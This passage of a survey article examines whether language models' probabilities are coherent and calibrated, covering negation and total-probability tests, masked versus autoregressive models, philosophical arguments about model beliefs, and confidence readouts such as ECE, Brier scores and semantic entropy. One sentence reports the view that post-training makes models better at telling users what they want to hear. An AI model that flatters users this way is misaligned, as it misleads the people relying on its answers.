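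| Sum that should equal zero | Terms added minus terms subtracted | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.1 |
| P(A and B) + P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.2 |

A model that pulls its probabilities towards 0.5 can also pass the negation test perfectly but fail with three exclusive options. If each probability moves a fifth of the way to 0.5, underlying probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for a statement and its negation become 0.34 and 0.66, which still sum to 1. For three exclusive options, underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, which sum to 1.10.

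The resemblance to people does not show that the models reason as people do. Zhu and Griffiths point out that answering 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern with larger errors. The larger models in each family had smaller errors, and some models in later results err in the opposite direction.

### Ten questions about the same item

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested several rules at once on 160 items. Each item contained a text and three labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked the model whether that label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, the model had to choose one of the three labels.

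One study compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. It took Qwen's probabilities both from the first token of its answer and from numbers it wrote out. The probabilities of a label and its negation should sum to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.293 for Qwen's token probabilities, 0.122 for its written probabilities and 0.064 for Jev's probabilities.

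Because exactly one of three labels applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for the other two forms, even if the model picks the wrong label. The actual averages show where each readout goes wrong:

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it this label? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not this label? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
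| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | Not tested |

Qwen's token probabilities were too low for all three forms, and in 196 of 480 pairs it answered "no" both to a label and to its negation. The word "not" can't fully explain this, because the average was even further from its target when the question named the other two labels. Qwen's stated probabilities erred the other way, with "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in only 10, so much of the incoherence depends on whether the probabilities are taken from the tokens or stated by the model.

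A pull towards 0.5 would produce averages close to Jev's for the single labels and for "one of the other two", but not for "not this label". Jev's probabilities for the three single labels summed to 1.14 on average. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71, the opposite of the human pattern of sums above 1.

These results come from one language model with its reasoning turned off. The battery also doesn't measure whether a model knows anything. As Li, He and Li note, a model that always gave the coherent averages in the table, regardless of the text, would satisfy every rule.

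### Working through a hidden cause

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models with reasoning turned on followed the law of total probability. The items included inspection logs for faulty equipment and reports from sources with known track records. In one type of item, the model had to judge whether a claim was true without being told whether the source was careful or careless.

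Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a source is careful, a 90% chance that the source's claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that it is true otherwise. The probability of the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model gives 0.70 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Potash asked each question separately and measured the gap between the direct and calculated probabilities in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In this example the gap is 0.42. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

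Potash also asked some items in three wordings. If a model's gap changes sign with the wording, its answers are unstable, and averaging them should help. A gap that persists across all three wordings is a more serious failure.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Persistent gap clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes |
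| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is calculated from a subset of the items and gives large gaps more weight. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers.

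For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was less than two percentage points. All seven models had small gaps on the artificial items that stated every number. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts and evidence stated in words such as "usually", where Gemini's average reached 0.64 and Haiku's 0.80. Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. GPT and Opus used 400–500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used 4,400–7,200.

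Within each model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the one assembled from parts went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40–0.62). Part of this correlation is expected, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. A large gap can therefore flag an unreliable answer, but it doesn't show which answer is worse. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the direct one was usually worse. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the assembled answer had the larger average error.

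### Tests on stored facts

Most of these tests use forecasts or text in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about facts stored in the weights. A model has not stored next week's stock return, and it can label a passage by reading it. Potash replaced the real names in some claims so that models could not answer from memory. Incoherence in these tests shows that a model's answers to separate prompts don't come from one distribution, but it doesn't show that the weights hold conflicting facts. A model that passes might still give incoherent answers about stored facts, such as people's birthplaces.

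Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, came closer by using 517 claims, many of them historical or scientific, with no accompanying text. They asked models for the probability of each claim, its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by more than 10 percentage points in 59% of pairs for GPT-4o and 94% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the more specific claim less likely in only 66% of pairs, but ties counted as failures even though probability theory allows them. These are older models, and the researchers chose uncertain claims, so the results don't show how coherent models are about settled facts.

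Multiple-choice questions provide a more direct test. Each has one correct option, so a model's confidences across the options should sum to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six post-trained models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that the models had to answer from memory. They asked about each of the four options separately. When the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer, the four confidences summed to roughly 198–315% on average, depending on the readout. When the user appeared to have suggested it, they summed to 135–243%.

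Open questions have no fixed list of options, but the confidences in different answers should still sum to at most 1 if only one can be right. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and asked the model how confident it was in each answer. The sum of its stated confidences in the different answers to a question differed from 1 by 5.1 on average, so it was typically around 6. When the model's probability of "True" was used as the confidence instead, the average difference was 4.1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) brought such sums closer to 1 with training that rewarded accurate confidence.

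When confidence is measured as the share of sampled answers that agree, the shares of the different answers always sum to 1, so Matta and colleagues needed another test for this measure. They used two-step questions such as "Where was the director of this film born?" and compared the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in the second step alone, after telling it who the director was. They reasoned that the full question can't be easier than one of its steps, but the model was more confident about the full question in 31% of cases. When the model stated its confidence directly, the rate was only about 5%, mainly because almost all the stated values were close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences.

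The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the model is almost sure that the director is a famous person whose birthplace it knows, but the real director is obscure. It will be confident about the full question. After learning the real name, it should become less confident, because it doesn't know where that person was born. This drop in confidence doesn't violate the rules of probability, so the comparison is a fair test only if the model had already identified the right director.

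Some of the violations will also be due to chance. If a model's true confidence was 50% on both questions, 16 samples of each would give the full question the higher estimate in about 43% of cases. Drawing more samples and testing only questions whose first step the model reliably gets right would show how much of the 31% remains.

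## Why training on text does not guarantee one consistent set of probabilities

The incoherence researchers have measured in current models could come from flaws in particular systems or from how any language model works. Several arguments support the second explanation. These arguments differ for masked and autoregressive models because the two make different sets of predictions.

### Masked models make more predictions than one distribution can fit

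A language whose only words were "yes" and "no", and whose texts were all two words long, would have four possible texts. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. A masked model that fills one blank at a time makes four predictions: the chance that the first word is "yes" for each possible second word, and the chance that the second word is "yes" for each possible first word.

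A model's four conditional probabilities for a pair of yes/no words may not fit any joint distribution. Suppose the model gives "yes" in first position a probability of 0.9 if the second word is "yes" and 0.5 if it is "no", so the first word depends on the second. If the model also gives "yes" in second position a probability of 0.5 whatever the first word is, then the second word doesn't depend on the first. Dependence between two words is mutual, so these probabilities are inconsistent.

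Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, give the general count for texts of L words and a vocabulary of V words:

free numbers in one distribution = V^L − 1

free numbers in the single-blank predictions = L × V^(L−1) × (V − 1)

For ten-word texts and a ten-word vocabulary, one consistent set of probabilities has about 10 billion free values, while the predictions for a single blank have 90 billion. Predictions with several blanks add more. *ConTestS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) gives an example with two hidden words. The model gives "yes" in the second position a probability of 0.9 and, once that word is visible, gives "yes" in the first position 0.9 as well, so the probability of "yes yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If both probabilities are 0.1 when the model fills the blanks in the other order, the probability of the same two words is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

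The count shows only that conflicts are possible. Wagner and colleagues point out that a model is always consistent if it fills blanks by counting phrases of a fixed length in its training text, because all its predictions come from the same counts.

Trained masked models give conflicting probabilities. Young and colleagues gave UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each version of a question had the same words but presented different ones as blanks already filled in. On average, two versions produced different answers 14% of the time. The researchers also tested RoBERTa on 7,431 sets of four phrases, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Eight predictions link the words in each set, and if they are consistent, any seven determine the eighth. The model's prediction differed from the calculated one by a factor of about 2.2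 or more on average, and some calculated probabilities were above 1.

Accuracy doesn't seem to require these conflicts. In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) took BERT's predictions for pairs of words and calculated the consistent distribution closest to them. That distribution's single-blank predictions were better than BERT's own in all four comparisons on one data set and slightly worse in all four on another.

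### An autoregressive model has one distribution, but over strings

An autoregressive model of the two-word language makes only three predictions: the chance that the first word is "yes", and the chance that the second is "yes" after each possible first word. These predictions determine the probability of every text through multiplication, and any three values produce a valid distribution. The same holds for longer texts, where a vocabulary of V words and a length of L give V^L − 1 free predictions. Young and colleagues note that even an untrained model produces a valid distribution.

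Wagner and colleagues nevertheless report inconsistency in autoregressive models. They tested 18 models, 11 of which they class as autoregressive, by comparing the two orders of filling a pair of blanks. The difference was significantly skewed in one direction for all 18 on Wikipedia text and for 16 on news. With at least 11,000 word pairs per model, even a tiny skew would be significant, while large errors that cancel out would go unnoticed. More importantly, they had to instruct the autoregressive models to fill in the blanks, using a different prompt for each step. The mismatch is between answers to different prompts, so it doesn't contradict the count.

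An autoregressive model makes a separate prediction for what follows each prompt. It can assign any probability to "yes" after "Is Florence in Italy?" and, independently, any probability to "yes" after "Is it false that Florence is in Italy?" and still define a valid distribution over strings. As with a fact and its reverse, the next-token loss has no term that ties the two probabilities together.

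Matta and colleagues argue that separate prompts about facts give separate estimates of quantities that belong to the same set of possible worlds, so the two answers should be coherent even if they are probabilities of different things. If they aren't, either the underlying beliefs are incoherent or the readout distorts them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing coherence within one role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. This restriction seems reasonable when a prompt asks for someone else's opinion, but it doesn't justify incoherent answers to two plain questions about Florence.

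### From the probability of a sentence to the probability of a fact

The probability that a text continues with "Dante was born in Florence" differs from the probability that he was born there, because most continuations would be about something else. A text also can't continue with both "Dante was born in Florence" and the equivalent sentence "Florence is Dante's birthplace" at the same point, so the two continuations can't both have a probability of 1, even if it is certain that he was born there.

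*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to Paris being the capital of France, 0.15 to Toulouse and 0.05 to Marseille. The probabilities that each city is *not* the capital should then be 0.2, 0.85 and 0.95. These sum to 2, which is correct for the probabilities of facts, because two of the three negative statements must be true. But no model could assign them to three competing continuations, whose probabilities can sum to at most 1.

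Researchers therefore need a rule for converting string probabilities into confidence in a fact. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups answers by meaning and tracks the probability outside the listed meanings. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) examines three rules for yes/no questions. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, other affirmative words 0.05, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and everything else 0.18.

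| Rule | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All affirmative replies | 0.55 + 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Affirmative replies as a share of affirmative and negative ones | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) | 0.86 |

Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The first ignores synonyms of "yes", and the second counts irrelevant replies against the statement. The third leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question, and they see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" and a 12% chance of "Probably" into one number. The rules also don't specify which of several equivalent questions to use. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against basing probabilistic models of the world on token probabilities at all.

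In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend the third rule. They exclude replies such as "I am quite sure" so that they can later check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its confidence. That is a good reason to separate the two, but it doesn't show that the remaining ratio measures how strongly a model believes something.

### A proof that negation leads to incoherence

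Asher and Bhar offer what they present as a proof that language models must be incoherent. They call an output a strong hallucination if the model's probability for it differs significantly from the probability in every logically possible world. Their argument has two parts:

- If a model gives any probability to other strings, its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to less than the required 1.
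- Every logical truth must have probability 1. There are many of them, such as "not (Q and not Q)" for every statement Q, and a distribution over strings can't give a probability of 1 to more than one string.

Both parts are mathematically sound, but they depend on treating the probability of a string as the model's degree of belief in what the string means. Asher and Bhar justify this by saying that a model's distribution determines what it affirms, just as a person's degree of belief should determine what they sincerely assert. But a meteorologist who is certain of rain may be unlikely to say "It will rain" as her next sentence, and even less likely to say "It will not rain". The probabilities of the two sentences then sum to far less than 1, even though her beliefs are coherent. The first part also shows only that the sum differs from 1, not that it differs by much. If the other strings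 have a total probability of 0.001, the sum is 0.999.

The argument does not apply to a yes/no readout. A model can give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation while spreading the rest over other replies, and the third rule in the table would correct for those replies. Asher and Bhar's own results also support this. After training on question answering, their larger BERT and RoBERTa models answered every question about simple negated sentences correctly. Asher and Bhar suggest that this worked because the models treated "yes" and "no" as the only options.

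They also argue that a long chain of reasoning will eventually contain an error, because each step has a probability below 1 and the product keeps shrinking. At 0.99 per step, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37. Long chains may well contain more errors, but this argument doesn't prove it, because the product is the probability of one exact string, not the probability that the reasoning is correct. If a correct step has 1,000 equally likely wordings, each has a probability of at most 0.001, even if the model never makes a mistake. A model that always picks its most likely continuation can also be right at every step while giving each one a probability below 1.

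### Text by authors who disagree

Training text contains contradictions, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that learns such text well should reproduce them. It could then assign a probability above 50% to a statement and also to its negation.

Disagreement among writers doesn't by itself make a model's probabilities inconsistent. Suppose 70% of writers accept a claim, 30% reject it, and each answers consistently. A model that matches their answers will say "yes" to the claim 70% of the time and to its negation 30% of the time. More generally, any weighted average of coherent probabilities is coherent if the weights are the same for every claim.

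People who write "Is it true that …?" may differ from people who write "Is it a myth that …?" Suppose 70% of the answers to the first question are "yes", but sceptics write more of the texts that contain the second, and 60% of its answers are also "yes". A perfect predictor of this text will give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to 1.3 instead of 1. Making them sum to 1 would make it worse at predicting the text. The same happens if individual writers contradict themselves.

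This suggests that training on consistent text should help. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson argue that T5 models pretrained on carefully designed artificial text hold coherent degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which they trained a new model on partly artificial text and controlled how much of it was contradictory. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was, though ordinary training text is much harder to control.

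### The cost of checking coherence

The work of finding and removing every contradiction in a model grows very quickly with the number of facts. The linear program that finds the best Dutch book needs a column for every possible outcome. The study of stock returns had four outcomes, but 30 independent yes/no facts have over a billion, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A cleverer method may avoid listing them all, but probably not in every case. If we give every statement in a list a probability of 1, these probabilities are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, which Stephen Cook proved NP-complete in 1971, as Hofweber and colleagues note. Checking probabilities for coherence, known as probabilistic satisfiability, includes this problem as a special case and is therefore NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists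 doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the list.

The result also limits what a fast model can do. Suppose a model could accept any list of premises that can be true together and always answer in a way that fits them. One could then solve the satisfiability problem by asking the model about each basic fact in turn and adding each answer to the premises. So if P ≠ NP, a fast model must fail on some lists. But the result concerns lists of unlimited length, and the hard cases may be contrived. It also applies equally to people and to any other computer program. It can't explain why a model gives incoherent answers about a statement and its negation, because checking that the two probabilities sum to one takes a single addition.

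A weaker standard may be more realistic. *Revealed Rationality* mentions a 2016 criterion for assigning probabilities to logical statements, which requires only that no computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

Philosophers disagree about whether incoherence is a fault in a language model. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models are arational, like a toaster, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to them. An irrational person, by contrast, breaks norms that do apply. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an imagined scene is not, and that a base model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. On this view, even an accurate internal model of the world would serve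 to predict text, so it would not consist of beliefs.

In their view, post-training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire truth as a standard, and coherence norms begin to apply. They support this with a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are, as measured by the sum of squared errors. For example, a model gives a statement 0.7 and its negation 0.6:

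| Probabilities | Squared errors if the statement is true | Squared errors if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

A system that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid incoherence, although not every coherent set is more accurate.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to inferring how a model works from what training rewards, as people often do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Predicting text could likewise lead a model to represent what is true. This answers the claim that a text predictor can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. It only partly answers Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a base model may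 represent the world accurately but deny that truth is the standard for those representations.

The disagreement is about what makes an internal state a belief. Hofweber and colleagues think it depends on what training selected the state to do. Herrmann and Levinstein think it depends on how well the state fills the role of belief. They set out four requirements, which a state can meet to different degrees: coherence, accuracy, working the same way across subjects, and guiding the output. On their view, severe incoherence is a reason to doubt that a model has beliefs, rather than evidence that it has irrational ones. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) takes a pragmatic approach to deciding when "irrational" is a useful description, drawing on how social scientists interpret strange behaviour in other cultures.

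The claim that post-training makes truth the standard is also open to doubt. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein say such training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Post-training may also change little in practice. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that instruction training changed neither the accuracy nor the logical coherence of Mistral 7B on one test of implied facts. This result doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, since a norm can apply to a model that fails to meet it, and instruction training is not the same as training for truthfulness.

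Keeling and Street think the evidence that models have degrees of belief is inconclusive, and that current methods might not measure them even if they exist. People who rely on a model's probabilities don't need to settle this question, because betting on incoherent probabilities can lose them money whether or not the model believes anything.

### Which arguments force a contradiction

Next-token prediction alone does not force every autoregressive model to contradict itself about facts. Suppose we have a list of 1,000 complete descriptions of how a fixed set of facts might turn out. We can give each yes/no question about those facts a probability equal to the share of descriptions in which the answer is "yes". These probabilities are coherent because they all come from the same list, and each is easy to calculate. An autoregressive model's predictions after one prompt don't restrict its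 predictions after a different prompt, so some model's probabilities of "yes" match these shares as closely as we like. Such a model would be coherent about these facts even if it got some of them wrong.

The arguments that prove contradictions must occur each depend on a further condition. Asher and Bhar's proof requires treating the probability of a sentence as belief in it, which is hard to justify. The argument from disagreement holds for a model that predicts its training text perfectly, if the mix of answers in that text changes with the wording, as in the "myth" example. The argument from computing time shows that a fast model must fail on some long lists of premises if P ≠ NP. The surplus of predictions in masked models and the independence of prompts in autoregressive ones show only that the form of the model does not rule out contradictions.

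## How confidence is read from a model and scored against the truth

Researchers can check a model's coherence without knowing which answers are right, but they need to know this to measure its calibration. Measuring calibration also requires choosing how to read confidence from the model and how to score it. The same model can look badly overconfident under one method of reading confidence and nearly calibrated under another.

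### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.5, and gets three right in each group. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20.

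The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, the three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the two wrong ones 0.81 each, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.90 and the score is 0.29. Lower is better on both measures.

If the model had said 0.6 all ten times, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.24. Both are better, but a constant can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The original confidences didn't help either, since the answers at 0.9 were right no more often than those at 0.5. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with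 ties counting as half. A model with the same accuracy can do better on all three measures:

| Confidences in ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 (three right), five at 0.5 (three right) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 0.6 (six right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Five at 0.8 (four right), five at 0.4 (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. A model that answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly and always states *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.24 here. Miscalibration adds 0.05 to this baseline in the first row, and discrimination subtracts 0.04 in the third. The baseline depends on accuracy, so a model that is right 20% of the time can score 0.16 by giving every answer a confidence of 20%.

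Bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.91, all of them right, and 50 at 0.99, of which 45 are right. All 100 fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. The equal-count variant, adaptive calibration error, uses the same formula but puts the same number of answers in every bin. With two bins of 50, the error would be 0.09. This variant works badly when a readout can take only a few values, because the bins then split answers with the same confidence.

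### The likelihood of the answer

The simplest measure of confidence is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Equivalent answers such as "Florence" and "Florence, Italy" split the probability between them, so each may score low even if their combined probability is high. Length also lowers the score, since five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.59.

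A fixed list of candidates avoids the first problem. Kissling and colleagues used one in their calibration study, which is based on BEAR, a collection of 7,731 facts in 60 relations. They wrote out a full statement for every candidate, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and computed the log-likelihood ℓ of each. The confidence in the best candidate is its share of the total:

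C = exp(ℓ_best) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

Averaging the log-likelihood over the tokens instead of adding it up removes the penalty on length. But it brought the candidates' scores so close together that one model, OPT-1.3B, never had a confidence above 0.5. Accuracy also fell.

With the summed version, most models were overconfident, and the masked ones were the most overconfident. A masked model doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so Kissling and colleagues masked each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities. They think this substitute is the main reason for the difference. Double counting probably contributes. Suppose a model associates Dante with Florence four times as strongly as with Rome, and the two cities are otherwise equally common. In an autoregressive model that reads his name first, this association counts once, when the model predicts the city, and the confidence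 in Florence is 0.8. In the masked calculation, the association counts again when the model predicts the name from the city, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and the confidence rises to 0.94.

Subtracting the second-best candidate's confidence from the best one's reduced the error for every model on BEAR, with Gemma 7B's falling from 0.077 to 0.046. Part of the gain comes from lowering the confidence of overconfident models. The resulting margin is not a probability, because two candidates tied at 0.5 have a margin of 0 even if the chosen one is right half the time.

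### Judging a proposed answer

Kadavath and colleagues show the model an answer and take the probability it assigns to "True" as its confidence, which they call P(True). This avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the answer, but some probability can still go to replies other than "True" and "False". Dividing the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False" corrects for this, as it does with "yes" and "no".

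*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters, each in base and post-trained form. Dividing by the sum reduced the average ECE from 0.34 to 0.21 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69. The division doesn't remove a general preference for "True", which raises confidence in false statements too.

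Their own method, contrastive likelihoods, turns the question around. It compares how likely the model is to write a claim after a prompt that describes a factual statement (q₁) and after one that describes a non-factual statement (q₀). Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds that the claim is true = log q₁ − log q₀ + log(share of claims that are true / share that are false)

If a claim is three times as likely after the factual prompt, its probability of being true is 0.75 when half of all claims are true, but 0.25 when only one in ten is.

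The subtraction should cancel anything that affects both likelihoods equally, such as a rare name in the claim. Srey and colleagues prove a bound for the case where the share of true claims is known and the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square calibration error is then at most

σ × √(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the calibration error is zero.

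Contrastive likelihoods had the lowest average ECE of the ten methods tested, 0.115, and their AUROC of 0.69 about matched that of the better version of P(True). But a score based on sequence probability, probably their main competitor on calibration, had a lower ECE in six of the eight languages. Contrastive likelihoods had the lower average ECE because of Hindi and Thai, where their ECE was about 0.06. Their AUROC in those languages was only 0.58 and 0.60, and their Brier scores were close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

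The low ECE there seems to come largely from confidences clustered around 0.5, which are well calibrated whenever half the test statements are true. Srey and colleagues divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which pulls the probabilities toward 0.5. A ten-token claim that is three times as likely after the factual prompt gets a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.75. When they varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% without adjusting the formula, the ECE rose to about 0.4 at the extremes, the same as for a constant confidence of 0.5. Using the correct share in the formula lowered the ECE to as little as 0.04, but users seldom know that share.

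The method is more convincing in English, where it had the highest AUROC of all, 0.78. Srey and colleagues used the English signal to improve results in Hindi. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to give Hindi claims the same contrast, log q₁ − log q₀, as their English translations. This raised its Hindi AUROC from 0.57 to 0.71 without any Hindi truth labels. Training it to match the two likelihoods separately instead had almost no effect.

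### Agreement among sampled answers

Semantic confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that have the most common meaning. Suppose that of ten answers, four are "Florence", three are "in Florence, Italy", two are "Rome" and one is "Naples". The most common wording has a share of 0.4, but seven of the answers mean Florence, so the semantic confidence is 0.7.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the whole distribution over meanings:

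H = −Σ_m p_m × log p_m

where p_m is the share of replies with meaning m. With natural logarithms, the ten replies above have an entropy of 0.80. If the three wrong replies had all said "Rome", it would be 0.61, although the semantic confidence would still be 0.7. Entropy therefore also reflects how scattered the alternatives are.

Entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before its calibration error can be measured. Kissling and colleagues computed entropy over the answers a model gives to five wordings of a statement and subtracted it from 1. The resulting score had a calibration error of 0.124 for RoBERTa-large but 0.433 for Llama 3.1 8B, a far more accurate model. Entropy may rank answers well even when such a conversion gives misleading probabilities.

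Both measures depend on settings unrelated to the model's knowledge. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes them to 0.84 and 0.16. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, since a true share of 0.7 will often come out as 0.6 or 0.8. Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing, which is difficult for pairs like "Glasgow" and "Scotland". More samples or better grouping won't reveal a misconception that the model repeats every time.

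### Confidence that the model states

Getting a model to state its confidence requires only a prompt, so the method works with any chatbot. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, compared several such prompts. One asked for a single answer and its confidence. Another asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and the researchers took the most probable one. All five models they compared showed less extreme overconfidence with the three-answer prompt. Accuracy and the ranking of answers barely changed, so this prompt mostly lowered the stated confidence.

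They also propose a score that shows a weakness of ECE. It imagines users who accept an answer only if its confidence is at least t. A user gains 1 from a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) from a wrong one. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence s is worth

s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A wrong answer is penalized by 1.40 at a confidence of 0.9 and by 3.62 at 0.99. The corresponding Brier penalties are much closer, at 0.81 and 0.98. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688), but their average scores were −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had a stated confidence close to 100%.

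A stated number may also refer to something other than the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models to state their confidence after each reply, and to state 0 if they had not answered. The models followed this instruction after 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. When they didn't follow it, most models typically stated 1, and two Claude models often gave values such as 0.95. These values may express confidence in the decision to abstain rather than in an answer, so Şenol and colleagues calculate calibration only from replies that contain an answer.

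Models also respond unpredictably to expressions of confidence in the input. Kissling and colleagues changed BEAR's statements to forms such as "I'm 25% confident that Balach Marri died in Afghanistan". Accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, even though the same phrase preceded every candidate and so should have made the model less certain without changing its choice. Even "I'm 100% confident" lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Adding "possibly" improved calibration more reliably but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

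### Averaging over paraphrases

Combining token probabilities with paraphrase consistency gave the best calibration in the BEAR study. Kissling and colleagues worded each statement five ways, chose one of the resulting answers, and added up the model's confidence in that answer across the wordings that produced it. They then divided by five, so each wording that gave a different answer counted as zero.

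| Model | Average accuracy | Error, one wording | Error, margin | Error, averaged over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (masked) | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.144 |
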